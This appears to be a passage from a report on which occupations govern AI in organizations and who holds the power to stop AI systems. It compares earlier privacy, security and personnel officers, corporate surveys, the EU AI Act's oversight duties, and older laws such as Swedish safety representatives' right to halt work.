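Bamberger and Mulligan deliberately chose people known as leaders in the field, who may overstate their own influence. Ari Waldman, a law professor, interviewed engineers and other technology workers for *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) and found that the privacy officers' ambitions seldom reached the people designing products. Both findings could be true, since an officer can have the chief executive's attention and still be unknown to most engineers.

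In-house lawyers, security staff, and people from marketing and government relations all had a claim to privacy work. Many of those who took it on were lawyers, and privacy officers commonly report to the general counsel. The professional body now called the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) started in 2000 and introduced a certification exam a few years later. IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (2024) traces the practice to law and policy in the 1970s and 1980s and says new technology later required training in technology, business and design as well. The association sells training and certificates, so it has an interest in describing the field as a profession. Still, it gave generalist lawyers an inexpensive way to specialize.

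In the same report's survey, the average organization handled 4,935 privacy tasks in 2023, and 60% of them were requests from individuals about their own data. About 24% were vendor reviews or assessments of a project's effect on privacy or data protection. Privacy staff could most easily object to a system before launch during these reviews and assessments, but the figures do not show how often they did or whether anyone listened. The American health rules make the privacy official responsible for developing and carrying out policies but do not mention a power to stop anything.

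European law requires many organizations to appoint a data protection officer and forbids them to dismiss the officer for doing the job. In the IAPP survey, as summarized by Jones, Kanthasamy and colleagues (2024), about 70% of organizations in Europe and about 40% in North America had such an officer.

### Information security officers

Companies began hiring chief information security officers in response to theft, before regulators required them to. In 1994 hackers including Vladimir Levin, working from St. Petersburg, moved about $10 million out of Citicorp customers' accounts. The bank recovered all but about $400,000. In 1995 it hired Steve Katz, whom the industry usually calls the first chief information security officer. Since 2017, New York's financial regulator has required most of the banks and insurers it supervises to designate such an officer, who must report to the board in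 writing at least once a year.

Information security work was contested by the computing departments that ran the systems, the internal auditors who tested them, and corporate security departments, which often employed former police officers. Most of the new specialists came from computing. Their best-known credential, the CISSP exam, dates from 1994. Executives could check these specialists' knowledge more easily than that of personnel managers, who could never show that their procedures had prevented a lawsuit. A security specialist could demonstrate a weakness by breaking into the company's network in front of its directors.

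Many security officers report to the chief information officer, whose projects run late when security staff raise objections. This reporting line is awkward for a security officer who may need to stop one of those projects.

Security staff can stop more activity than privacy or personnel staff can, as the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax illustrates. Richard Smith, its former chief executive, described the events to a House subcommittee that October. On March 9 the security department told staff to patch a known flaw in web software within 48 hours. Nobody patched the copy behind the site where consumers disputed errors in their credit files, and from May intruders used it to steal data on about 147 million people. On July 29 the security department noticed suspicious traffic and blocked it. The next day it saw more and took the site offline.

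The security department failed to get a patch installed for more than four months, yet it suspended a public website within a day of noticing the attack. It could shut the site down itself, while the patch depended on other people's work. The shutdown is also evidence against the expectation that the person officially responsible will differ from the person who stops the system, since stopping intruders was the department's job.

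AI faults will rarely be as easy to act on as the intrusion at Equifax, where nobody had a reason to defend the intruders. The charge nurse in Henderson, for example, had good reasons to defend the sepsis alert.

### Speed, entrants and power

| | Personnel managers | Privacy officers | Security officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First specialist jobs | Early 1960s, at military contractors | 1990s | Mid-1990s, at a bank |
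| Sign that the job had become ordinary | Equal opportunity offices at 40% of sampled employers by the mid-1980s | Data protection officers at 40% of surveyed North American organizations in 2024 | New York's requirement of 2017 |
| Where entrants came from | Labor relations and hiring | Often law | Mostly computing |
| Usual superior | Head of personnel | Often the general counsel | Often the chief information officer |
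| Power gained | To question hiring and promotion | To review projects; sometimes to shape design | To cut off access and suspend systems in an emergency |

In all three cases, a few exposed companies created jobs quickly, and the rest took about two decades or more to follow. The milestones are only roughly comparable, because the surveys sampled different organizations and an employer can have a privacy officer without using the title of data protection officer. AI oversight could settle faster because companies now have compliance, privacy and security departments that can take it on, and privacy staff have already begun to do so.

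The people who took these jobs all came from occupations already inside the company. Personnel managers and privacy lawyers applied methods from their old work to the new problem, and neither group had to show that the methods worked before getting the job. This fits the prediction that the AI oversight title will go to people whose concepts apply to many systems at once.

An occupation's growth is a poor guide to its authority to stop decisions. Personnel managers grew in number more than almost any other occupation in business but gained little of that authority. Security officers did gain it, mainly because they could operate the controls and because an intrusion in progress leaves little time for discussion.

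Three cases can support only a modest forecast. Even if new oversight work went to an occupation already inside the company only 37% of the time, three randomly chosen cases would all show that pattern about one time in twenty. These three were also not chosen at random. They are well known because the jobs lasted. Companies also appointed thousands of coordinators for the year 2000 computer problem, whose jobs disappeared soon after the date passed.

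The cases also share a country and, largely, a legal system, so they may be closer to one observation than to three. Dobbin adds a little support by noting that other specialists took charge of workplace safety and employee benefits and relied on their own professional methods in those areas too. But including bank risk officers might have led to a different conclusion about power, because their employers can fail if nobody says no.

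The history is mainly useful for showing what is possible. An occupation can win oversight work without a license or proof that its methods are effective, and it can keep that work for decades with little power to stop the activities it oversees. But none of the three occupations had to oversee a product that made clinical or lending judgments and that an outside company could change overnight.

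## Which occupations govern AI in organizations now

Companies have so far given AI oversight to departments they already had, much as they did with equal opportunity and privacy. Surveys disagree about which department. Each survey has a different group of respondents, and they answer different questions, such as who writes the policy, who approves a purchase or who takes the blame. Almost every sponsor also sells something to the people concerned, such as certificates, audits, software or recruitment, so the results should be read with some caution.

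### Privacy and legal departments in 2024

The most widely quoted figures come from the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), published by the IAPP, a privacy association, and Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. More than 670 people in 45 countries answered its survey in spring 2024. Privacy departments had primary responsibility for AI governance in 22% of organizations, legal and compliance in another 22%, IT in 17%, data governance in 10%, ethics and compliance in 6% and security in 5%. No organization had put human resources or marketing in charge.

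Very few organizations had a separate department for AI governance. The IAPP's *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* describes an earlier survey in which 60% of respondents said their organization already had a dedicated AI governance function or would probably have one within 12 months. A "function" may be less than a department, but many of these plans seem to have ended as extra duties for existing staff.

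The privacy function has primary responsibility for AI governance at 22% of organizations. AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?*, a trade press article, puts the share at 67%, but that figure measures confidence in complying with the European Union's AI Act. According to the IAPP's one-page summary, 67% of organizations where privacy staff were in charge were confident of complying, compared with 52% of all organizations.

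Even 22% is probably too high for companies in general. Ashley Casovan, who runs the IAPP's AI Governance Center, told AdExchanger that surveying privacy professionals "introduces a little bias." The association's next governance survey, described in *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025), also went to its own members. A company without privacy staff is unlikely to appear in such a sample.

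In the 2024 data, IT was in charge of AI governance at 28% of the organizations that did not use AI, but at only 10% of those that used it for automated decisions. Legal and compliance led at 26% of the organizations using AI for automated decisions. IT may govern AI by default until the systems start making decisions that could lead to lawsuits. Larger companies also use more AI, though, so company size could explain part of the difference.

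### Different questions, different owners

Later surveys asked different groups different questions. In October 2026, the security research company IANS and the recruiter Artico Search published answers from 514 chief information security officers (CISOs). *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports those answers in detail. *When Tech Leads and Legal Follows* (Carbone, 2026) gives early results from a survey by the American Arbitration Association, where Carbone is general counsel. *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026), by the auditing firm Schellman, covers purchasing. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, asked who would be responsible if AI did harm (ISACA, 2026).

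| Question | Who answered | Main answers | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which department has primary responsibility for AI governance? (IAPP) | 670+ people, 2024 | Privacy 22%, legal and compliance 22%, IT 17% | Training and certificates |
| Which executive is primarily accountable for it? (Hinton) | 249 CISOs, revenue under $1 billion | CISO 26%, chief information officer (CIO) 20% | Security research; recruitment |
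| | 192 CISOs, $1 billion to $10 billion | CIO 38%, CISO 11% | |
| | 73 CISOs, $10 billion or more | Chief AI officer 22%, CIO 18%, CISO 7% | |
| Who has final authority over new AI systems? (Carbone) | 262 legal, technology and other senior leaders | Chief technology officer or CIO 57%, chief legal officer 5% | Dispute resolution |
| Who decides on buying and adopting AI? (Schellman) | Organizations, 2026 | CIO or head of IT 42%, chief data or AI officer 16%, chief executive 10% | AI audits |
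| Who is ultimately responsible if AI causes harm? (ISACA) | 3,400+ audit, security and privacy staff, 2026 | Board or executives 28%, don't know 20%, CIO or chief technology officer 18%, CISO 13% | Training and certificates |

All of these answers could be true of the same company. Its privacy office may write the AI policy while the CIO buys the systems and the board is accountable for any harm they cause.

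Two of the surveys are still hard to reconcile. Carbone found legal or compliance teams involved in AI governance at only 29% of organizations, against 91% for IT, while the IAPP found legal and compliance in charge at 22%. If both samples described the same companies, legal and compliance teams would be in charge at about three-quarters of the organizations where they were involved at all. More likely, the IAPP reached companies with unusually active privacy and legal staff. Carbone's figures are also provisional, since they cover only the first 262 respondents. The final sample was 500 senior leaders at organizations with revenue of at least $100 million, according to the American Arbitration Association's *The AI Governance Gap*.

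Only 7% of CISOs at the largest companies named themselves, and that answer deserves more weight because it goes against their own interest. Chief AI officers came first in that group with 22%, compared with 18% for the CIO. Those shares represent only about 16 and 13 CISOs, so another sample could easily reverse the order.

Between 15% and 19% of the CISOs surveyed, depending on company size, said that no single executive was accountable for AI. *The Hidden Cost of Enterprise AI* (2026), from the AI security software vendor WitnessAI, found that responsibility for AI risk defaults to the CIO or IT, although no role has a majority.

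These results fit the prediction that the title will go to people whose concepts apply to many systems at once. But the prediction now looks rather weak, because an IT department's access rights and activity logs apply as widely as "risk" and "compliance" do. It is more useful for ruling out product specialists than for deciding between lawyers and technologists.

### Who may halt a system

EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) is the only one of these surveys that includes a direct question about who has the authority to stop AI. In January and February 2026, a research firm surveyed 500 leaders, all directors or more senior, at American technology companies with at least 5,000 employees. Half said that their AI governance or ethics leaders had full independent authority to halt high-priority or revenue-generating projects that failed safety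 and ethical guardrails. Another 42% said that the board or chief executive had to intervene or approve such a halt.

Half is surprisingly high and probably overstates how free these leaders are to act. Respondents were mostly describing other people's authority, which the governance leaders themselves might describe differently. The question covered projects that fail an established guardrail, so the leader may only be applying a rule executives have already approved. It also did not separate blocking a project before launch from suspending a system customers already use, which would usually cost far more.

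The same respondents said that 52% of department-level AI initiatives ran without formal approval or oversight. Governance leaders can hardly halt projects they do not know about. The results also do not identify the leaders' occupations, so they do not show whether lawyers, engineers or privacy staff hold the authority.

When ISACA asked how quickly an organization could halt an AI system after a security incident, 56% of respondents did not know, 32% thought it would take an hour or less, and 7% thought longer. According to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, only 12% said their organization had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* adds that 39% did not know whether a documented process existed.

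Some of this ignorance is normal, since an auditor in one office of a multinational may have no reason to know the shutdown time. But these people work in audit, security and privacy, and a company would probably turn to some of them in such an emergency. The question also described the easiest case, since people rarely defend a security incident like the intrusion at Equifax.

ISACA came closest to asking about overrides when it asked how people supervise individual AI actions. Humans approve most actions beforehand at 36% of respondents' organizations, review selected actions afterward at 26%, and step in only when alerted at 11%. Another 20% of respondents did not know. The people who approve actions in advance can presumably reject them, which makes them overseers in the strict sense, but the poll does not show whether they are nurses, loan officers or IT staff.

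### Certificates in AI governance

Associations have moved quickly to certify people for AI oversight. The IAPP offers the AI Governance Professional (AIGP) certificate. ISACA announced three credentials: Advanced in AI Audit, Advanced in AI Security Management and Advanced in AI Risk, the last of which is due in April 2026.

It is unclear how many people hold any of the AI governance certifications. The IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (2025) is based on answers from more than 1,600 people in over 60 countries, and the IAPP says that holders of its AIGP certificate earn 26% more than people with no certification. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the certificate, because holders may also be more senior, work in richer countries or have other qualifications. Heather Domin, who heads the responsible AI office at the IT company HCLTech and holds the certificate, says in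 the IAPP's 2025 report that it "stands out when recruiting new staff."

In spring 2024, the IAPP found that about 98% of organizations expected to need more people for AI governance within a year, but only 8% were recruiting AI governance professionals. Most seem to have planned to use existing staff.

Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework*, published by the IAPP in September 2026, sorts AI governance work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. It draws on four years of IAPP surveys and on public job descriptions from January to July 2026. Casovan concludes that the work "is not limited to one person or role."

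The IAPP sells a certificate and might have preferred to find a single profession, so its conclusion that there isn't one carries some weight. But the conclusion also suits its business, because a definition that includes engineers, lawyers and auditors gives it more possible customers. Such a broad definition doesn't help any occupation hoping to own the field. On Abbott's theory, an occupation wins work by keeping others out, and a certificate open to all of them cannot do that.

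### Privacy staff and lawyers

Privacy staff argue that they have done much of the work of AI governance for years under other names. In *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*, Troester-Falk lists risk assessment, vendor oversight, documentation and human review among the tasks privacy staff already know.

Company histories support the argument. In the IAPP's 2025 report, IBM says its privacy office extended its data privacy assessment program to cover AI and eventually became the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. At Randstad, a staffing company, the joint legal and data protection department runs AI governance. It recognized the legal implications of machine learning in 2018 and then brought in IT.

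Testing is the weak point when privacy offices oversee AI. Troester-Falk, who comes from the privacy field, says that privacy staff can require a bias test but that data scientists should choose the measures and run the test. Security staff should test whether an attacker can manipulate the system. Many companies have too few people in these technical jobs, or none, so the privacy office is left with the whole job, including catching bad results that it lacks the skill to find.

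Troester-Falk cites the IAPP's salary report for the claim that 68% of privacy staff do this work. *IAPP Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, an article by the privacy software vendor Captain Compliance, traces that number to the IAPP's 2024 governance report instead. The article says that 36% of respondents in the salary survey had AI responsibilities, nearly all of them alongside privacy work. The two surveys reached different groups, so both figures may be correct, but the larger one is weak evidence that the profession has already taken over AI oversight.

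Lawyers claim to know what an AI system could cost the company in court or with a regulator. Their main credential is the license to practice law, which employers respect far more than any AI certificate. They are also well placed in the hierarchy, since 23% of AI governance departments in the IAPP's 2024 data reported to the general counsel, compared with 17% to the chief executive and 14% to the CIO.

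Carbone argues that legal teams should have influence to match their accountability for lawsuits and regulatory trouble. Carbone wants companies to agree on triggers for legal review, such as a system that handles personal data or deals directly with customers, and to set up a standing committee that includes lawyers. These are fairly modest proposals, mainly for lawyers to be consulted, and they may be realistic given that only 5% of chief legal officers have final authority over new systems. Carbone also advises legal teams to ask IT for a list of the AI systems in use, but they will have trouble stopping any system that is missing from it.

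### IT and security staff

IT has an advantage because it can enforce limits on AI directly. IBM's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026) argues that human approval cannot keep up once AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, make thousands of decisions a day, so technology leaders have to build limits into the systems, including "when they must stop." If companies accept this, part of the authority to halt AI will pass to whoever sets those conditions, possibly without anyone noticing. IT staff also need a certificate less than their rivals do, because they already control access to the software.

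Some technology and operations executives freely use their power to block AI. In *AI agents are going rogue* (Kell, 2026), Thimaya Subaiya, head of operations at the networking company Cisco, said he would not authorize any AI agents from outside vendors. Cisco built its own platform, which about 90,000 employees can use. Employees may also create agents, but a central team has to approve them and had approved around 700 by September 2026. Few companies could build such a platform, so most CIOs will find it harder to refuse outside products.

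Technology executives may also have less control over AI than their titles suggest. In an IBM survey of 2,000 of them in early 2026, reported by CIO Dive, 70% said teams were deploying AI faster than IT could track it. Two-thirds of CIOs and chief technology officers said their organizations held them accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. IBM sells tools for this problem, but the admission is still awkward for these executives because they are the people who most often approve new systems.

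Schellman points out that in most organizations where one executive decides whether to buy AI, the same person answers for any failure. An executive with both roles, such as a CIO, has an incentive to rate the risk as low, and no other department is in a position to object. Schellman benefits from raising this conflict of interest because it sells independent reviews, which are one remedy, but the conflict is real.

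Security staff make a related claim to AI oversight, based on their work monitoring and defending systems. Deloitte found that 49% of organizations in its survey had a CISO in 2026, up from 31% in 2023, and describes the job as expanding from "security gatekeeper to enterprise risk orchestrator." Some CISOs are also earning the privacy profession's credentials. Gu, a security chief at the health company Haleon, holds the AIGP and argues in *The CISO's new privacy mandate in enterprise AI governance* that security leaders should help turn privacy principles into controls that the company can enforce.

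A newer job, head of AI security, exists at 65% of companies with revenue of $10 billion or more, though only 18% make it a dedicated position. Among companies with revenue under $1 billion, 44% have the job: 6% as a dedicated position and another 38% combined with other duties. Coker (2026), in *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations*, gives the smaller companies' figure as 6%, which exaggerates the gap because, according to Hinton, it counts only dedicated positions.

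Security staff can often shut a system down, but their expertise is mainly in attacks and leaks, which gives them little basis for judging whether a loan decision is unfair or a treatment is unsafe. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) warns that CISOs could still be held responsible for incidents they cannot prevent.

### Internal auditors

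Internal auditors offer independence. Under the profession's Three Lines Model, managers run the business and are responsible for its risks, risk and compliance staff advise and challenge those managers, and auditors check both groups and report to the board. Auditors also know how to test whether a control works and document the result, and ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit credential builds on those skills. Casovan told AdExchanger that companies are bringing assurance staff, including accountants and internal auditors, into AI reviews.

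An auditor who decides whether an AI system may run can no longer check that decision independently. Many audit departments have already taken on work outside audit, and adding AI oversight would make this conflict worse. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Collaboration Without Compromise* cites a global study in which 71% of senior internal auditors had responsibilities outside audit and 32% of chief audit executives were responsible for their organization's risk management program.

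Auditors also have doubts about their own readiness. In the Internal Audit Foundation's *New Survey from The IIA and AuditBoard Report Reveals Growing Awareness* (2026), only four in ten of more than 370 senior audit leaders in North America thought their departments were adequately prepared to detect or respond to fraud that uses AI. Judging the company's own AI is further from an auditor's usual work than catching fraud, so auditors are unlikely to be much more confident about it. The Internal Audit Foundation's *Internal Audit Is Being Asked to Do More With Less* (2026) describes departments with growing duties and limited staff. An auditor's report can lead a board to withdraw a system, but it will usually arrive too late to prevent the first harm.

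### Chief AI officers

A chief AI officer is supposed to understand both the technology and what the business wants from it. The job has no standard training or license, and the person in it may have come from engineering, law or general management. So the 22% figure for the largest companies is weak evidence of which occupation is coming to govern AI there.

Chief AI officers also compete with chief data officers, whose title is older. JD Supra's *The State of AI* summarizes a survey of nearly 110 large companies, which found that 90% had a chief data officer. Schellman counts chief data officers and chief AI officers together, so its figures don't show which of them approves AI purchases.

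Companies often want a chief AI officer to spread the use of AI, which gives the officer the same conflict of interest as a CIO. One remedy is to separate promoting AI from overseeing it. Boston Consulting Group has a chief AI ethics officer, who oversees its risk process together with a council of senior executives. According to the IAPP's report, the council reviews every high-risk use and gives guidance on it. This makes it harder for one executive to approve a favorite project without scrutiny, although guidance is weaker than a veto.

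### Clinicians, social workers and other experts in the field

Surveys of corporate executives include little about the professions whose work AI is changing, because physicians, nurses and loan officers rarely run a department that could appear on a questionnaire about AI governance. Their claim to oversee AI is based on knowing how a wrong answer affects a patient or client, and their credential is usually the license or degree they already have.

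*Building and Governing AI Systems* (Yoo, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) argues that social workers should hold decision-making jobs in product management, governance, technology leadership, work with grant recipients, and policy. AI now helps decide who gets benefits, how agencies rank child welfare cases, and how crisis services respond to callers. Social workers use these systems and deal with the consequences, but according to the paper, they are rarely present when people decide what a system should predict or what score should trigger action.

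The argument is mostly that social workers learn to assess clients in much the same way that designers study users, by watching and interviewing them where they use a product. Yoo and colleagues compare the nine competencies required in American social work education with a product manager's tasks and find that existing master's programs already teach much of what the job needs. They also note that the United States had 221,791 licensed clinical social workers in 2020, the largest group of licensed behavioral health specialists.

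In Abbott's terms, the paper redescribes a technical setting as a question of client welfare, which would make it a matter for social workers. This is persuasive for a threshold that decides which families a caseworker visits. But similar training does not show that social workers would make better decisions than the people who hold these jobs now, and the paper does not compare results. Its main example, the product manager, is also an odd route to authority, because product managers decide which problem the team will address next but usually have no formal power over the engineers and designers and have to persuade them.

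Clinicians in England have a firmer claim to AI oversight. NHS England, which runs the country's public health service, requires both the makers of health software and the organizations that deploy it to designate a Clinical Safety Officer, according to Yoo and colleagues. The officer must be a senior clinician with current professional registration, so a privacy lawyer with an AI certificate would not qualify. The officer is accountable for the system's safety documentation, but that does not amount to the authority to switch the system off.

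## Laws that give someone the power to stop

England's rule on Clinical Safety Officers names an occupation but doesn't give its members the power to stop a system. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that people be able to stop a high-risk AI system but lets each organization decide who those people are. Older laws on radiation, medicines, personal data and dangerous work specify who holds the power to stop, and experience with them gives some idea of how well the AI Act's approach is likely to work.

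### What the AI Act requires

The Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that screens job applicants, scores people for credit, helps decide on public benefits or supports the police, as well as AI in some products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and toys. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which is usually the vendor, and the deployer.

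Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. Overseers must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output and to interrupt the system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure," according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the deployer generally may not act on a match until at least two qualified people have confirmed it.

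Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. If a deployer has reason to think that a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the regulator without undue delay. A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

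Article 14 requires a stop button, and Article 26 requires the organization to suspend a dangerous system, but neither expressly allows the overseer to press the button when a manager objects. The Act requires overseers to have "authority" but does not define it, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organize their own staff. A bank could let a loan officer override individual credit scores, reserve suspension for an executive, and plausibly claim to comply.

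Early advice to companies tends to favor the smaller power, which is to override individual decisions. *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a compliance guide, uses a recruiting tool as its example and recommends trained human resources staff and an override option for automatic rejections. These measures would help an applicant whose rejection looks odd to a recruiter, but they would do much less about a tool that ranks older applicants slightly too low every time, because no single rejection would look wrong.

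The Act doesn't name an occupation. A nurse, engineer, lawyer or recruiter could qualify, and the employer decides what counts as competence unless a regulator or court disagrees.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). There is therefore no record yet of how overseers use their powers under the Act, and evidence from the older laws is the best available substitute.

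### Four laws that name the holder

| Holder | Power | Who can lift the stop | Protection from reprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation safety officer in American hospitals (10 CFR 35.24) | To "stop unsafe operations" | The rule does not say; presumably the officer or hospital management | A separate federal rule protects staff who report violations or refuse to take part in them |
| Quality control unit at American drug makers (21 CFR 211.22) | To "approve or reject" every drug product | Only the unit can release a batch | None in this rule |
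| Data protection officer in the EU (GDPR Articles 38 and 39) | To advise and monitor, with no power to stop | Not applicable | The employer may not dismiss or penalize the officer for doing the job |
| Safety representative in Sweden and Norway | To halt work that puts workers in immediate danger | The representative, once satisfied, or the state inspectorate | No liability for losses the stop causes; the employer may not worsen the representative's working conditions |

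In a hospital, the radiation safety officer is the closest match to an AI overseer. A hospital that uses radioactive material needs a license, and its management must appoint an officer who agrees in writing to run the radiation protection program. The hospital must give the officer "sufficient authority, organizational freedom, time, resources, and management prerogative" to find problems, stop unsafe work and check that the problems have been fixed. It must also put the officer's authority in writing, so the officer can show a signed document to a physician who disputes a stop.

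Under the training rules for the post, health physicists, medical physicists, nuclear pharmacists and some physicians can qualify. These few occupations share legal jurisdiction in Abbott's sense, and an outsider with a short certificate could not get the job.

Nobody seems to count how often these officers stop anything. An accident at a cancer clinic in Indiana, Pennsylvania, suggests that the right to stop unsafe work may not help when staff don't believe a warning. In November 1992, a radioactive source broke off inside a patient there. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's investigation found that a wall-mounted radiation alarm had gone off and that staff had taken it for a malfunction. They sent the patient back to her nursing home with the source still inside her, and she died five days later. Federal rules already required the clinic's owner to have a radiation safety officer.

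In a drug factory, a finished batch stays in quarantine until the quality control unit has reviewed the records and released it. If the unit does nothing, the batch can't ship, so a production manager who wants to ship early has to win the unit's approval. With most AI systems, the person who wants to stop has to persuade others.

The unit's authority also covers goods that another company makes under contract. In March 2021, Johnson & Johnson said that its quality control process had caught a substandard batch of Covid-19 vaccine ingredient at a plant run by a contractor, Emergent BioSolutions. The press reported a loss of up to 15 million doses. Few organizations that deploy a vendor's AI system have a similar right to reject an update before it reaches their staff.

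The American rule specifies a function but not an occupation, since the unit can be any person or group the company designates. It gives the unit's staff no special protection from dismissal. Their position probably depends on the Food and Drug Administration, whose inspectors can read the records and see who released what.

European data protection officers have strong protection but little power. Their employer may not instruct them on how to do the job, and they report to the highest level of management. They can advise against a project but, unlike a regulator, cannot ban the processing of personal data, so the company can go ahead anyway.

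It would be hard to give data protection officers a veto without weakening their independence. In a 2023 case about the German company X-FAB Dresden, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an officer has a conflict of interest if their other duties involve deciding why and how the company processes personal data. An officer who regularly decided which AI systems could use customer records might have such a conflict. Internal auditors face the same difficulty.

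### Stopping work in Sweden

Swedish safety representatives have both protection and the power to stop dangerous work, and Sweden publishes figures on how they use that power. They are ordinary employees, such as assistant nurses, teachers and bus drivers, who take on the role alongside their jobs. Workplaces with at least five regular workers must have one. The local union usually appoints the representative, normally for three years, according to the Swedish Work Environment Authority (Arbetsmiljöverket) in its report to the government, *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024). The right to stop dangerous work dates from 1974, according to Kjellberg's (2019) history of Swedish labor relations.

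Arbetsmiljöverket's *Suspension of work by safety representatives* describes how a safety representative can stop work. The danger to life or health must be serious and immediate. The representative tells the employer that the work has to stop and records the reason in writing. If the employer agrees, the two sides fix the problem, and work resumes when the representative accepts that it is safe. If the employer disagrees, it must call Arbetsmiljöverket, which normally inspects the workplace the same day or the next. Arbetsmiljöverket then either prohibits the work or lets it resume, and both sides can appeal to an administrative court within three weeks.

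The employer therefore cannot overrule the representative on its own. The paper workers' union's form for recording stops (Pappers, 2024) specifies that a stop still applies if the employer tries to do the job personally. It also reprints the section of the law that frees the representative from liability for damage caused by the stop. Norway's law is very similar. A representative may halt work until the Labour Inspection Authority decides whether it can continue, and is not liable for the company's losses.

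The Arbetsmiljöverket annual report for 2025 counts the stops that employers asked the authority to review.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops that employers contested | 103 | 103 | 90 | 76 | 112 |
| Inspections in those cases | 62 | 47 | 39 | 31 | 51 |

In 2021, 30 of the cases concerned Covid-19. Health and social care had the most cases in 2025 (36), followed by education (19) and transport (12). The most common reasons were threats and violence, and problems with the indoor environment. Aktuellt i Politiken's *Över 1 000 strider om skyddsombudsstopp*, a news item from October 2026, reports that employers have asked the authority to lift stops more than 1,000 times, which is about ten years of requests at the recent rate.

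Sweden had about 96,000 safety representatives in 2023, so employers contest roughly one stop a year for every 1,000 representatives. The total number of stops is higher, because nobody has to tell the authority about a stop that the employer accepts. If employers accepted nine stops for each one they contested, which is only a guess, about one representative in 100 would order a stop each year.

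The annual report does not show how often inspectors side with the representative, which would be the most useful figure for judging the power. In many cases, according to the report, the authority gets the two sides to agree on a solution, so it neither inspects the workplace nor makes a decision. An "upheld" rate would therefore leave out many of the stops that worked. It would also leave out stops that employers accepted at once, which are probably the clearest cases.

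JO's *Granskning av Arbetsmiljöverkets ageranden i fråga om personlig skyddsutrustning*, a review by Sweden's Parliamentary Ombudsman of how the authority handled protective equipment, describes a safety stop that the authority did uphold, at the Serafen care home in Stockholm. On April 7, 2020, early in the pandemic, the authority prohibited close work with patients there, under threat of a fine, until staff wore both a visor and a face mask. Two days later it attended a conference on protective equipment called by the association that represents Sweden's municipal and regional employers. The authority had agreed within days with the low-paid care workers who stopped work, but the dispute then moved to a level where employers had better access than the workers did.

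Representatives use a milder power much more often. They can ask the employer for improvements or an investigation, according to a handbook from the union Akavia (2025). If the answer is unsatisfactory, they can ask the authority to rule while work continues. The authority received 469 requests for a ruling in 2025, about four for every contested stop.

The numbers may be low because employers usually fix dangerous work when a representative threatens to stop it, or because representatives are afraid to use the power. There is some evidence of fear. In 2023 and 2024, a research company ran focus groups for the authority with 54 people from unions and employers' organizations. Blue-collar union participants said that people avoid the role because they worry about falling out with managers and colleagues, and that insecure jobs make this worse. Participants from white-collar and professional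 unions listed a lack of authority among the main obstacles, even though the role carries the legal power to shut down a workplace. The participants were experienced organizers describing other people's reluctance, so the focus groups cannot show how common it is.

Safety representatives in Sweden have extensive formal protection. *Section 10 of The Swedish Work Environment Act* bars anyone from hindering them in their duties or giving them worse pay or conditions because of the role. Those appointed by a union under a collective agreement also count as union representatives, which gives them further job protection, according to OSHwiki, an encyclopedia run by the EU's workplace safety agency. Employers still sometimes fail to involve them. Naturvetarna (2026), a union for scientists, describes cases in which employers cited secrecy and administrative burden as reasons. The union won symbolic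 damages for the representatives and itself, mainly to make the point that employers have to involve representatives in time.

The Swedish power would not have helped Adam Hart, because it covers danger to workers and the sepsis protocol endangered a patient. A representative could probably use it to stop a warehouse robot that keeps hitting people. It would not cover a lending model that turns down the wrong applicants, or most of the harms for which the AI Act requires oversight. Lund (2026), in *AD*, also reports an October 2026 Labour Court ruling that representatives may not act for individuals without their consent, although three of the seven judges disagreed. A representative who thought scheduling software was mistreating one colleague would therefore have to ask that colleague first.

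### Comparing the AI Act with the older laws

| | Named post | Independence | Protected tenure | Default of stopping | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation safety officer | Yes, with set qualifications | Partial; management appoints the officer | Partial, through whistleblower rules | No | Inspections of the license |
| Quality control unit | Yes, as a function | Partial; the company designates it | No | Yes, before release | Inspections of the factory |
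| Data protection officer | Yes | Strong | Yes | No | The regulator can ban processing |
| Swedish safety representative | Yes | Strong; the union or workers choose | Yes | Yes, once someone has ordered a stop | Usually within a day or two |
| AI Act overseer | No | None specified | None specific to the role | Only once the deployer has reason to see a danger | The regulator receives a notice |

None of the older laws has every feature. The drug rule works without protected tenure, probably because every sale requires the quality manager's signature, so the manager does not have to start a confrontation to be heard. The Swedish representative does, and therefore needs protection from the employer and a quick decision by someone else.

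The AI Act is weakest on independence and tenure. An employer can choose the overseer, set their targets and move them to another job after they stop a system the employer wanted to keep running. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the Act, but reporting a breach is different from suspending a system that may turn out to have been working properly. Union contracts or national law may give more protection to workers who override AI, and the Act allows member states to adopt rules on AI at work that favor employees.

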